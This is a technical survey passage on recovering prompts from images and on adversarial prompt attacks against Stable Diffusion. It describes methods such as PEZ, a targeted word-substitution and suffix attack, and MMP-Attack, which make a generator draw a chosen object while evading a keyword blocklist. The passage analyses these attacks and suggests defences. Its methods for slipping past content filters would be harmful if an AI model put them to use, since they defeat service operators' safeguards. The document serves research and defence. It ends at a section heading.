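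The search can optimize the prompt's vectors freely and round them to real tokens only at the end, as QF-Attack's gradient search does with characters. But the nearest real token may be far away, and the finished prompt then works much worse than the vectors did. The search can instead move back to a real token after every step, but if the step is small, the nearest token is the one it just left, so the prompt doesn't change.

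Wen and colleagues took their solution from research on binary neural networks, whose weights can have only two values. Engineers train such networks by keeping a continuous copy of the weights and rounding it whenever they run the network. PEZ does the same with tokens:

1. It starts with one continuous vector for each token of the prompt, copied from randomly chosen real tokens.
2. It finds the real token nearest to each vector. These tokens form the current prompt, $P'$.
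3. It runs $P'$ through the text encoder and calculates the loss and its gradient at $P'$.
4. It applies that gradient to the continuous vectors, not to $P'$, and returns to step 2.

With $\gamma$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, one round is

$$P'=\text{Proj}(P),\qquad P\leftarrow P-\gamma\,\nabla_{P'}\mathcal{L}(P').$$

The update passes the gradient through the projection unchanged. Differentiating the projection would give a gradient of zero, because a tiny change in $P$ almost never changes which token is nearest.

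In a made-up example, the vocabulary has three words with two-dimensional embeddings: "car" at (0, 0), "bicycle" at (5, 0) and "bird" at (0, 5). The target image shows a bicycle, the prompt has one token and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient is (−10, 0) at "car" and (2, 0) at "bicycle".

| Round | Continuous vector | Nearest word | Gradient at that word | Updated vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
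| 1 | (0, 0) | car | (−10, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | car | (−10, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 0) | car | (−10, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 4 | (3, 0) | bicycle | (2, 0) | (2.8, 0) |
| 5 | (2.8, 0) | bicycle | (2, 0) | (2.6, 0) |
| 6 | (2.6, 0) | bicycle | (2, 0) | (2.4, 0) |

A search that returned to the nearest word after every round would go from (1, 0) back to (0, 0) and stay at "car" forever. PEZ adds up the small steps until they reach "bicycle". After round 6, however, the nearest word is "car" again, so the search can also leave a good prompt. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) found that the quality of PEZ's prompts swung widely from round to round, with occasional sharp peaks, so they kept the best prompt from all 3,000 rounds instead of the last.

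### How well the recovered prompts worked

Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on Stable Diffusion 2, which replaced OpenAI's text encoder with one from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. They ran the search on the same OpenCLIP model, ViT-H. They then used a separate, larger model, OpenCLIP ViT-G, to score the results by the cosine similarity between its vectors for the target image and the generated one. Two images usually score much higher on this measure than an image and a text do.

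The experiment used 100 images from each of four collections: LAION (mixed web images), MS COCO (everyday photographs), Celeb-A (celebrity portraits) and Lexica.art (AI-generated paintings). The scores are averages over five runs.

| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| Projection after every step (AutoPrompt) | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
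| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

CLIP Interrogator, a popular tool, writes a caption with a captioning model. It then searches a bank of more than 100,000 artist names and stock expressions and adds the ones that CLIP matches best with the image. With only eight tokens, PEZ performed nearly as well as CLIP Interrogator's full-length prompts on LAION and MS COCO, and better on portraits, for which the bank has few useful words. CLIP Interrogator did clearly better on Lexica.art, but its bank contains most of the phrases in that collection's prompts.

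PEZ's large lead at eight tokens is less impressive than it looks, because the limit probably cuts off many captions before the tool can add any phrases. Captions from a similar model averaged 10.6 tokens in the test by Williams and colleagues.

The continuous vectors also contributed little to these scores. The version of AutoPrompt tested here returns to real tokens after every step, yet it scored only 0.005 to 0.009 lower than PEZ. Wen and colleagues argue that PEZ is less sensitive to the learning rate, which matters when it is impractical to tune the rate for each image.

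The prompts mix real words with fragments and emoji. For a picture of a campfire under the night sky, PEZ found "milkyway" and "campfire" along with tokens that made no sense. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Guided Decoding*, offer an explanation. The ideal prompt $T$ for an image $I$ maximises $P(I\mid T)$, the probability that the generator draws $I$ when given $T$. By Bayes' theorem,

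$$P(I\mid T)=\frac{P(T\mid I)\,P(I)}{P(T)}.$$

Because $P(I)$ is the same for every prompt, the search favours texts that fit the image and that people rarely write (low $P(T)$).

### A shared encoder is not enough

The last row of the table shows a weakness of searching on the encoder alone. A soft prompt consists of free vectors that need not match any words. These vectors can also equal real token embeddings, so in principle a soft prompt can reach a loss at least as low as PEZ's. Yet the images it produced were far less similar to the targets, averaging 0.46 against 0.67 for PEZ, even though Stable Diffusion 2 used the same text encoder as the search.

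The likely reason is that the loss depends only on the pooled embedding, while the denoising network takes the token states as input and was trained on those of real text. *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* (Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that vectors learned without restriction usually end up far from those of real words. Such vectors can produce the right pooled embedding together with token states unlike any in the denoising network's training. Restricting the search to real tokens makes it harder but keeps the prompt within the range of inputs the generator was trained on.

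Free vectors work when the search includes the generator. Textual Inversion, an older method, learns a single vector by running the denoising network. On Lexica.art, Kim and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.697 for Textual Inversion and 0.743 for a 16-token PEZ prompt. Soft prompts therefore failed in the earlier test more because of the surrogate than because they are free vectors.

The same problem occurs with real tokens when the prompt is too long. Wen and colleagues found that longer prompts always lowered the loss, but the generated pictures were most similar to their targets at about 16 tokens. With more tokens, the search overfit to peculiarities of CLIP's score that the generator did not share.

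Kim and colleagues repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Lengthening the prompt from 16 to 32 tokens made almost no difference, and lengthening it from 16 to 64 lowered similarity by 0.015 to 0.038, depending on the collection. The peak at 16 is therefore shallow, but long prompts showed no benefit in either test.

### When the best-scoring prompt makes a worse picture

Williams and colleagues took 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, generated ten images from each with version 2.1, and used seven methods to recover a prompt from every image. Four of the methods (PEZ, GCG, and two versions of AutoDAN) used gradients to raise CLIP's similarity score, and a fifth tried random replacements. The sixth, BLIP-2, is an ordinary captioning model. The last, PRISM, uses a vision-language model to revise its prompts based on the images they produce.

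All five searches found prompts with higher CLIP similarity to the image than the prompt that had produced it. Prompts from BLIP-2 and PRISM had lower similarity but produced pictures closer to the originals. Average FID was 262 for PRISM, 270 for BLIP-2 and 280 for PEZ, compared with 210 for new pictures made from the original prompts. FID is unreliable for samples this small, which is partly why even the original prompts score so high. On a related measure better suited to small samples, PEZ and BLIP-2 were about level. GCG's prompts had higher CLIP scores than PEZ's but produced worse pictures. Williams and colleagues concluded that CLIP similarity is a "poor proxy" for what a generator will produce.

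Mahajan and colleagues had tried to remove the proxy altogether. Their method, PH2P, keeps PEZ's projection but replaces the loss with the generator's own:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,f(S))\big\|^2 .$$

PH2P adds noise $\epsilon$ to the target's latent, producing a noisy latent $x_t$ at noise level $t$. It then measures how accurately the denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates that noise when guided by $f(S)$, the token states of the prompt $S$. A prompt that describes the image well should improve the estimate. PH2P uses only the higher noise levels, because at lower ones a random prompt did nearly as well as the right one. The method requires white-box access.

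On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PH2P scored 0.77 on MS COCO and PEZ scored 0.72. But when Kim and colleagues compared the two on Stable Diffusion 2.1, PEZ scored higher on all four datasets, with 0.687 against 0.589 on MS COCO. PH2P is sensitive to its settings (in the original tests, changing the optimiser cut its score from 0.77 to 0.65), so Kim and colleagues may not have found good ones. It is unclear from these results whether searching through the generator is worth the computation.

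### From token search to natural language

Since 2025, most new methods have produced readable prompts, usually with help from a language model. Visually Guided Decoding, the method of Kim and colleagues, builds a prompt one token at a time. The language model proposes likely next tokens for each of ten unfinished prompts, and the method keeps the ten extended prompts with the highest value of

$$P_{\text{CLIP}}(I\mid T)\;P_{\text{LLM}}(T)^{\alpha}.$$

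The second factor is the probability that the language model assigns to the text. It offsets the preference for rare wording, and $\alpha=0.67$ sets its weight. The method requires no gradients. When the language model was also given the target image, the method beat PEZ on three collections but lost on portraits, where it scored 0.546 and PEZ scored 0.622.

This method still depends on choosing the right surrogate. On Lexica.art, it scored 0.735 with the OpenCLIP encoder that Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses, 0.655 and 0.626 with two of OpenAI's CLIP models, and 0.487 without CLIP. The mismatched encoders thus kept more than half of the gain over using no CLIP. The comparison may exaggerate the value of an exact match, because the scores came from another OpenCLIP model trained on the same LAION data as the matching encoder.

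Researchers have also kept improving the token search. *STEPS* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates which combinations of tokens are promising instead of following a gradient from one prompt to the next. *EDITOR* (2025) starts from a caption, refines its vectors and uses a separate model to turn them back into text. *Interpretable Prompts made Edit-Friendly* (Devulapally, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) aims for prompts in which changing one word changes only one thing in the picture. It also reuses recovered prompts, including PEZ's, on newer generators.

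Other recent work treats prompt recovery as theft, since people sell well-crafted prompts online. In *PROMPTMINER*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a captioning model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the generator's picture resembles the target, and then search for words that describe the style. They also use PEZ's text-to-image similarity as a smaller reward for unfinished prompts. The attacker must be able to query the generator but does not need its weights.

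*PromptEvolver* (Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues, 2026) runs a genetic search on whole sentences. A vision-language model writes ten descriptions of the target image, then repeatedly merges pairs of them, with the target image as input, and sometimes corrects a detail. The search keeps the descriptions that generate the images closest to the target. It tries 60 prompts and generates three images from each.

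As a baseline, Buchnick and colleagues had the same vision-language model write 60 descriptions at once and kept the best. This baseline matched or beat PEZ on all five of their collections, though the older methods used different generators. Human judges preferred the full search to the baseline in 521 of 956 comparisons (54.5%), so most of the quality seems to come from the vision-language model rather than the search.

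*PROVE* (Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal, August 2026) does not use a search. A vision-language model describes each object in the image, and CLIP is used to discard details that the image does not support. The number and position of objects come from an object detector, because CLIP is poor at counting and locating them. *PROVE* criticises PromptMiner for optimising the same similarity that it reports as a result. Its own comparison includes DINO, a vision network trained on images without captions and therefore independent of CLIP. The scores below are DINO similarities for pictures made with FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator, from 100 images in each collection.

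| Method | Approach | MS COCO | Lexica |
|---|---|---|---|
| PH2P | Token search through a generator | 0.033 | 0.137 |
| Visually Guided Decoding | Language model guided by CLIP | 0.357 | 0.468 |
| STEPS | Token search | 0.359 | 0.540 |
| BLIP | Plain caption | 0.426 | 0.535 |
| PromptMiner | Reinforcement learning, then style search | 0.518 | 0.742 |
| Vision-language model | Plain description | 0.578 | 0.621 |
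| PROVE | Description checked against the image | 0.660 | 0.741 |

On everyday photographs, a plain caption beat PH2P, STEPS and Visually Guided Decoding, which broadly agrees with what Williams and colleagues found two years earlier. PromptMiner beat the caption but not the vision-language model's plain description. Its extra search helped on the Lexica artworks, where the style matters as much as the objects. The table does not include PEZ.

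In 2026, someone who wants a prompt for a given picture therefore has little reason to use PEZ, or even to know which text encoder the generator contains. An attacker who must hide the change in a few added tokens still has reason to, because a full description of the target would replace the user's prompt instead of slightly altering it. The picture also depends on the starting noise, so the method in *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) recovers both the noise and the prompt.

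## Using reference images to make a prompt yield a chosen object or style

In January 2024, Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of search as PEZ to change only part of an existing prompt. Their gray-box attack starts from an ordinary sentence, such as one about a carton on a shelf, and changes a few words so that Stable Diffusion draws a toucan instead.

### What counts as success

The attacker begins with a clean prompt $x$ that has nothing to do with the target category $t$. The edited prompt $x'$ has to meet three conditions:

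$$C(\text{image}(x'))=t,\qquad Q(x',t)=0,\qquad \text{Sim}(x,x')\ge\xi .$$

A targeted attack must pass a much stricter test than an untargeted one. An image classifier $C$ must assign the generated picture to the target category. A keyword detector $Q$, which returns 1 if the prompt contains a word related to the target, must return 0. The edited prompt's similarity to the original must also be at least $\xi$.

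Zhang and colleagues give no value for $\xi$ and do not name the similarity measure, so in practice the third condition amounts to two editing rules. Under word substitution, the attacker keeps the nouns and may replace the verbs, prepositions, adjectives and adverbs. In "A carton rests quietly on the kitchen shelf", the attacker may change "rests", "quietly" and "on". Under suffix addition, the attacker keeps the whole sentence and adds five tokens at the end.

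Neither rule guarantees that the resulting prompt will read naturally. To make "The cliff offers breathtaking views of the ocean waves below" yield a pizza, the attack changed it to "The cliff meat pizz views of the ocean cryptocurrency below". The part-of-speech tagger had mistaken "waves" for a verb, so the attack replaced that noun too.

### Ten pictures, one direction

The search needs a target vector, and it comes from reference images. For each object, Stable Diffusion makes ten pictures from the prompt "a photo of" plus the object's name. CLIP's image encoder turns them into vectors $r_1,\dots,r_U$, with $U=10$, and the search minimises their average distance from the pooled embedding $f$ of the edited prompt:

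$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}=\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\big(1-\cos(r_u,f)\big).$$

Averaging the prompt's similarities to ten reference vectors amounts to aiming at a single target. If each reference vector is scaled to length 1 and $m$ is the average of the results, the loss equals $1-\|m\|\cos(m,f)$. Since $\|m\|$ is fixed, the search can lower the loss only by reducing the angle between the prompt's vector $f$ and $m$.

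Averaging the embeddings of several reference images keeps what the images share, such as a toucan, and tends to cancel out differences in pose and background. With only one reference, the search would also try to match the background. For example, if two references have embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), their average is (0.8, 0), so the search target lies along the first axis.

From there, the search works like PEZ's, projecting to the nearest real token in every round, but it can change only the tokens the editing rule allows.

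Making the reference images with the victim model slightly stretches the gray-box assumption. The attacker doesn't query the generator during the search, but must first use it to make ten pictures of each target, which are then reused for every prompt. Ordinary photographs would remove that need, but Zhang and colleagues did not try them. Pictures made by the victim model may be easier targets because they show an object, such as a toucan, the way that model already draws it.

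### Replacing words works better than adding them

The victim model was Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in December 2022. It uses the version 2 line's OpenCLIP text encoder, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), and Hugging Face's *coreml-stable-diffusion-2-1-base* page confirms that the encoder is frozen. The denoising network receives the output of the encoder's next-to-last layer, according to Stability AI's documentation on GitLink. The loss uses the pooled embedding from the last layer, so what the attacker optimises is slightly less closely related to what the generator receives than in version 1.4.

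ChatGPT wrote 100 clean prompts of at most 12 words, each about a different object. The ten targets were a rooster, a toucan, a mushroom, a pizza, a tractor, a warplane, a panda, a peony, a vampire and a zombie. Zhang and colleagues generated ten images for each of the 1,000 prompt-target pairs. They also ran two earlier attacks under the same editing rules, ATM (the white-box attack described above) and RIATIG (a genetic search).

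| Edit | Method | Pairs with at least one success in ten images | Successful images overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean prompt | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Word substitution | ATM | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Word substitution | RIATIG | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Word substitution | Zhang and colleagues | 44.8% | 25.7% |
| Five-token suffix | ATM | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Five-token suffix | RIATIG | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Five-token suffix | Zhang and colleagues | 35.1% | 17.9% |

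A pair counts toward the 44.8% success rate if at least one of its ten images shows the target. Only 25.7% of all the images did. If every image had the same independent 25.7% chance, about 95% of pairs would have had at least one success. Instead, more than half had none, and the pairs with at least one success averaged 5.7 successful images out of ten (5.1 with a suffix). So the result depends mostly on the prompt and the target, and much less on the starting noise.

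Suffixes brought the prompt closer to the references than substitution did, with an average similarity of 0.318 against 0.282, yet they succeeded less often. Williams and colleagues found the same weakness of CLIP similarity in prompt recovery. A likely reason is that adding a suffix leaves the full description of the carton and its shelf in the denoising network's input. Substitution keeps the state for "carton", which comes before the first replaced word, but it removes part of the description and changes the states of everything that follows.

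Replacing only verbs succeeded for 14.7% of pairs, only adjectives and adverbs for 8.3%, and only prepositions for 7.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that verbs are pivotal to the meaning of a prompt. Another possible explanation is that verbs offer more places to edit, since many of the prompts use two-word forms such as "is docked". Adding a two-token suffix succeeded for 14.6% of pairs, almost as often as replacing the verbs.

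Each extra token in the suffix helped, though the gains shrank after the third:

| Tokens added | Pairs with at least one success | Successful images overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 17.9% |

### Why RIATIG did so badly

*RIATIG* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) had reported far stronger results in its own tests, with success on nine of ten prompts for DALL·E mini and ten of ten for a public version of Imagen, without using either model's weights. The method starts with 300 variants of a sentence, generates a picture from each, and uses CLIP's image encoder to compare the pictures with a target picture. It then recombines and mutates the best variants over many rounds.

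The difference comes largely from the task. Liu and colleagues require the prompt to differ in meaning from a plain description of the target, but it does not have to resemble any particular starting sentence. Their mutations may also use words from the target's caption. One of their targets was a clock flying in the blue sky, and one of the prompts they show is "a colck is flying in the blue phoebe". Zhang and colleagues required RIATIG to keep the nouns of an unrelated sentence and avoid words close to the target, which ruled out most of what it had relied on.

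Liu and colleagues also measured success differently. They gave the picture to ViLT, a model that matches images with texts, along with the correct caption and 99 random ones. The attack succeeded if ViLT ranked the correct caption first, so a blurry clock could pass if none of the random captions fitted it better.

ATM was also not designed for this test, in which it had to minimise the matching loss instead of learning from the generated pictures. It reached a similarity of only 0.202 with a suffix and 0.170 with substitution. The comparison shows that the gradient search with projection suits this loss much better than ATM's search does, but it does not establish a general ranking of the three attacks.

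### A CLIP model as the judge

The classifier used to check whether a picture showed the target was itself a CLIP model, but Zhang and colleagues do not name the version. CLIP is easy to fool by optimising an image against it. *FuseDream* (2021) describes a test in which an optimiser raised a picture's CLIP score for "A photo of a cat" while the picture still showed a dog. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) reports that manipulated noise could outscore the output of a good image editor, and *FoCLIP* (2025) raised scores by an average of 27.3% while keeping the pictures presentable.

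In all three cases, a search adjusts the image to raise its CLIP score. The targeted attack adjusts only the text and doesn't use the resulting image, so it has no direct way to produce an image that the classifier labels as the target but that doesn't show it. The average rate of 0.1% for clean prompts is also reassuring. It would have been 10% if the classifier had been choosing among only the ten targets, because every clean image would have been assigned to one of them.

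A bigger worry is that the classifier may have counted near misses as successes. One of the successful peony prompts ends in "carnation", and one of the toucan prompts ends in "pelican". Some of those pictures may well have shown a carnation or a pelican that the classifier put in the nearest category it had. No human judges checked the success rates, so it is hard to tell how often this happened.

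### Changing the style and keeping the object

A style attack aims to turn the picture into an animation, an oil painting, a sketch or a watercolour while keeping the original object. The reference images show various things in the chosen style, so that they have the style in common.

The matching loss alone tends to push the object out. To protect it, Zhang and colleagues look for the dimensions of the pooled embedding that represent it, with a mask much like the one in QF-Attack. In "A dalmatian is playfully chasing a ball in the park", they replace the dalmatian with a ladybug, a white wolf and other random objects. With $f_x$ for the vector of the clean prompt and $f_l$ for that of variant $l$, dimension $j$ belongs to the mask if

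$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{sign}(f_{x,j}-f_{l,j})>9 .$$

With ten variants, the original value would have to be higher than all ten others. Unlike QF-Attack's rule, this one doesn't take an absolute value, so it leaves out any dimension that the dalmatian consistently lowers, and part of what identifies the object may go unprotected.

QF-Attack used its mask to choose what to change, whereas this attack uses it to choose what to keep. It adds a mean squared error over the masked dimensions to the matching loss:

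$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}+\frac{1}{d}\,\big\|f_x\odot I-f\odot I\big\|^2 ,$$

where $I$ is the mask and $d$ is the number of dimensions. In the earlier example, with $f_x=(3,4,5)$ and the mask (1, 1, 0), moving the prompt to (3, 4, −5) again costs nothing, while moving it to (4, 3, 5) adds $(1+1)/3\approx0.67$ to the loss.

The 100 prompts and four styles make 400 pairs. The last column below gives the share of images in which the classifier still recognised the original object.

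| Version | Pairs with at least one image in the style | Images in the style | Images with the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 17.5% | 3.7% | 93.2% |
| Substitution, with the protective term | 29.8% | 10.6% | 85.7% |
| Suffix, with the protective term | 28.3% | 10.5% | 87.8% |
| Substitution, without it | 54.5% | 30.1% | 68.4% |
| Suffix, without it | 66.5% | 39.3% | 71.4% |

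With the protective term, the attack did only slightly better than its rivals, which succeeded on 23.5% to 26.2% of pairs. Without it, the suffix version produced nearly four times as many images in the chosen style but lost the original object more than twice as often. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a trade-off that the attacker has to balance.

For the suffix version, the paper's own figures suggest that the term made the attack succeed less often. An attack should count as a success only if the same image has both the new style and the old object. Without the term, 60.7% of images lacked the style and 28.6% lacked the object, so at least 10.7% had both. With the term, only 10.5% had the style, so at most 10.5% had both. The real gap is probably wider. If style and object were unrelated, about 28% of images would have both without the term and about 9% with it.

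The suffix attack also succeeded more often at unprotected style changes (66.5% of pairs) than at inserting objects (35.1%). This is consistent with Du and colleagues' finding that objects compete for space in the picture. A toucan has to displace the carton, whereas a change to watercolour can keep it.

### Words that lead to the target indirectly

To make the prompts harder to spot, Zhang and colleagues removed non-English tokens from the search, along with the tokens of the ten words closest to the target in Word2Vec, a model that gives similar vectors to words used in similar ways. The attack then found other related words. Tractor prompts contained "deere", from the manufacturer John Deere. Rooster prompts contained "pollo", Spanish for chicken, which evidently had not been removed with the other non-English tokens. Pizza prompts contained "pizz" and "pepperoni".

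CLIP learned from captioned photographs, and a caption containing "deere" very often belongs to a picture of a tractor, so a tractor is a correct response to the word. Zhang and colleagues present such words as a vulnerability of the model, but the weakness in these examples is in the list of ten forbidden words, which was too short to cover the obvious associations. In the style attacks, the list did not even exclude "drawing" when the target was a sketch.

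A human reader would also notice such words, since "carnation" is odd at the end of a prompt about lipstick on a vanity. In a July 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues (a team with two of the same members) acknowledged that most attacks add a noise word or rewrite the prompt, and that such changes are easy to detect.

One unrelated word at the end of a sentence can override the rest of it, perhaps partly because some of the sentences only weakly constrain the image. Adding "pepperoni" to "A slot is placed carefully somewhere secure" produced an image of a pizza, and it is hard to say what a faithful picture of the original sentence would have shown.

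CLIP's classification of an edited prompt was a good predictor of whether the attack would succeed. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP as a text classifier and selected the prompts it assigned to the target category. Averaged over suffixes of one to five tokens, 66.9% of these prompts produced the target at least once in ten images, compared with 21.8% of all prompts. As the suffix grew from one token to five, the success rate rose from 60% to 74.3% for the selected prompts and from 4.8% to 35.1% for all prompts. Longer suffixes therefore seem to help mainly by getting CLIP to classify more prompts as the target.

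This check needs only the encoder, so it fits the gray-box setting. However, about a quarter of the five-token prompts that CLIP assigned to the target failed to produce it in any of the ten images.

### The target's outline in the first denoising step

Zhang and colleagues also looked inside the denoising network, which in each round shrinks the latent through a series of blocks and then enlarges it again. They examined the attention map from the first shrinking block in the first round, when the latent is still pure noise. For 83.6% of the successful prompts with a one-token suffix, they could recognise the category of the final picture from that map.

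The figure comes from a small group of successful prompts, because one-token suffixes rarely worked. Without the same inspection of failed prompts, we can't tell whether the outline predicts a successful attack or whether the first map usually resembles the final picture, whatever that picture shows.

Later work supports the broader idea that the prompt has most of its effect early in generation. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) withheld the prompt from the later rounds. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model that Zhang and colleagues attacked, using the prompt in only the first 20 of 50 rounds gave pictures with a CLIP similarity of 0.986 to those made with the prompt in every round. When the prompt was used in only the first ten rounds, the similarity was 0.902.

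A second experiment by Yi and colleagues, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, helps explain why suffixes work. They took 3,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", and swapped the states of their end-of-text tokens, including the ones that fill the unused places. The pictures mostly followed the prompt that supplied the end tokens, especially in overall shape, although colours from the original words sometimes survived. A suffix can alter all of those end states.

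Findings differ more on how much the earliest maps show. *D-Fusion* (2025) reports that these maps do not locate objects accurately because the layout is still forming, and that positions become precise only in the middle rounds. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because a rough outline could be enough to recognise a toucan without showing its exact final position.

In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison with failures, though for ordinary prompts. They trained a small network to predict the quality of the final picture from early attention maps. On SDXL and two newer models, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, it ranked a good picture above a bad one more than 90% of the time (an AUC above 0.9). In one example, the map for "building blocks" was scattered across the image in the fifth round, and the finished picture had none. *Hallucination Early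 Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) combines such maps with a forecast of the final image to decide whether to continue generation.

An attacker who has only the encoder can't use any of these signals, because even the first attention map depends on the denoising network's weights. The operator of an image service can compute the signals during generation.

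## Combining text and image targets in a four-token suffix

Zhang and colleagues counted a picture as a success if the classifier put it in the target category, even if the original object was still visible. *Cheating Suffix* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) requires the new object to appear and the original one to be gone. Its method, MMP-Attack, appeared in February 2024, a month after the attack by Zhang and colleagues. It adds four tokens to a prompt such as "a photo of car" so that Stable Diffusion draws, for example, a bird and no car. MMP stands for "multi-modal priors", because the search for these tokens targets a text and an image at the same time.

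### Texts group by sentence, pictures by subject

An experiment with 400 prompts motivated the use of both kinds of target. Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 100 sentence templates, such as "a {noun} is sitting on a bench in a park", and put "cat", "dog", "person" and "bird" into each. They computed a text embedding for every prompt, generated a picture from it with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and computed the picture's CLIP embedding. They compared the two sets of embeddings with t-SNE, which maps vectors with hundreds of dimensions onto two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together as far as possible.

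The text map mixed the four subjects because prompts from the same template were next to each other regardless of subject. On the image map, cats were near other cats and birds were near other birds.

Yang and colleagues also give distances for 12 of the prompts, which were made from three templates. In the text space, prompts from the same template were at most 1.8 apart, and prompts from different templates were at least 7.3 apart, even when both were about cats. In the image space, pictures of the same subject were at most 10.9 apart, and pictures of different subjects were at least 11.8 apart.

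These distances probably come from the flattened t-SNE maps rather than the original vectors. The distances between the three cat prompts are 7.9, 13.0 and 20.6, and the first two add up to almost exactly the third. If these were distances between the original vectors, the prompts would lie nearly on a straight line, which would be a strange coincidence in 768 dimensions. Since t-SNE does not preserve the distances between groups, the figures support the grouping but are little evidence of its strength.

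Yang and colleagues explain that the text encoder spreads its emphasis over all the words, while the image encoder concentrates on the main object. The text encoder's behavior is not necessarily a flaw. "A cat is sitting on a bench in a park" and the same sentence about a dog share nine of their ten words, and an embedding of the whole sentence should reflect that overlap.

### Why a text makes a weak target

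The vector of "a photo of bird" is a flawed target for an attacker who wants "a photo of car" to produce a bird. The two prompts share a template, so their vectors are already close, and any suffix moves the car prompt away from that template.

In a made-up example with three dimensions, the first number measures the "a photo of" wording, the second birds, and the third cars. The target text has the vector (4, 1, 0) and a bird picture has the vector (1, 4, 0). The attacker finds a suffix that increases the bird component and reduces the wording component.

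| Prompt | Vector | Similarity to the target text | Similarity to the bird picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of car" | (4, 0, 1) | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| The same with the suffix | (1, 1, 0) | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A search with only the text target would reject this suffix because it lowers the similarity, but a search with the image target would keep it.

*Cross the Gap* (2025) gives a separate reason to distrust similarity between texts. CLIP's training compares images with texts but never one text with another. Two captions can therefore match the same image equally well without being close to each other. If the image's vector is (1, 0), the captions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both have a similarity of 0.6 to it but −0.28 to each other.

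### The combined loss

MMP-Attack searches for the suffix $s$ that gives the highest value of

$$\cos\big(v(s),\,v_{\text{image}}\big)+\lambda\,\cos\big(v(s),\,v_{\text{text}}\big),$$

where $v(s)$ is the pooled embedding of the original prompt with the suffix. The vector $v_{\text{image}}$ comes from one reference picture of the target, and $v_{\text{text}}$ from "a photo of" plus the target's name. The weight $\lambda$ is normally 0.1. The original object appears nowhere in the formula apart from the prompt itself, so the search never directly rewards removing it. The car has to disappear as a side effect of moving towards the bird.

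The two targets are equivalent to a single target, as were the ten reference pictures of Zhang and colleagues. If both target vectors have length 1, the search looks for the prompt whose embedding is closest in direction to $v_{\text{image}}+\lambda v_{\text{text}}$. At a typical picture-text cosine similarity of 0.28, the two targets are 74 degrees apart, and a weight of $\lambda=0.1$ turns the combined target only about 5 degrees from the picture towards the text.

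Yang and colleagues tried eight weights from 0 to 1 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Very small weights worked about as well as the image target alone. Success increased up to a weight of 0.1, then fell quickly above it.

The fall probably has to do with the different ranges of the two similarities. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average CLIP score between the generated pictures and "a photo of [target]" was 0.200 without an attack and 0.265 with MMP-Attack, a difference of only 0.065. Similarities between texts can vary much more. Raising the text similarity by 0.2 adds 0.02 to the total at a weight of 0.1, but 0.2 at a weight of 1. The larger amount is about three times the 0.065 difference, so imitating the target sentence can then raise the total more than matching the picture can.

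### Which words the search may use

The search runs for 10,000 rounds, using PEZ's projection to the nearest token, and keeps the best suffix found. Each suffix takes about six minutes on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

The suffix may contain only tokens that form whole English words, since fragments could combine into words that don't exist. Yang and colleagues also excluded the target's name and the tokens whose embeddings were closest to it, to imitate a service that blocks certain words. Each target has a list of about 20 excluded words. The list for a bird includes "birds", "eagle" and "crow", but also "phone", "horse" and "knowledge", so closeness between token embeddings is a crude measure of meaning.

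The exclusions still allowed many other names for the targets. All eight suffixes that turn another object into a dog, four for each version of Stable Diffusion, contain "mutt", "chihuahua", "terrier" or "terriers". The four bird suffixes for version 2.1 include a tern, a finch or a hummingbird, and the car suffixes use words such as "buick", "pontiac" and "automotive". Yang and colleagues call the result a "cheating suffix" for this reason. They say that adding the target's own name to the prompt does not work, but their results table does not include that test.

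The gradient search also needs four tokens to start from. By default, it uses the allowed word closest to the target's name, repeated four times. The table compares this choice with random allowed words and with the end-of-text token, on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Starting tokens | Original object gone | Target present | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-text token | 82.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% |
| Random words | 84.1% | 82.0% | 74.4% |
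| Closest allowed word | 92.0% | 87.2% | 81.8% |

The end-of-text token is a poor starting point because it is not among the allowed words. The first projection therefore jumps to a distant word, and the search applies the gradient calculated at that word to a vector far from it. Even so, starting from the end-of-text token lowered the attack's success by fewer than ten percentage points, so a good starting point accounts for only a small part of that success.

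### Results on two versions of Stable Diffusion

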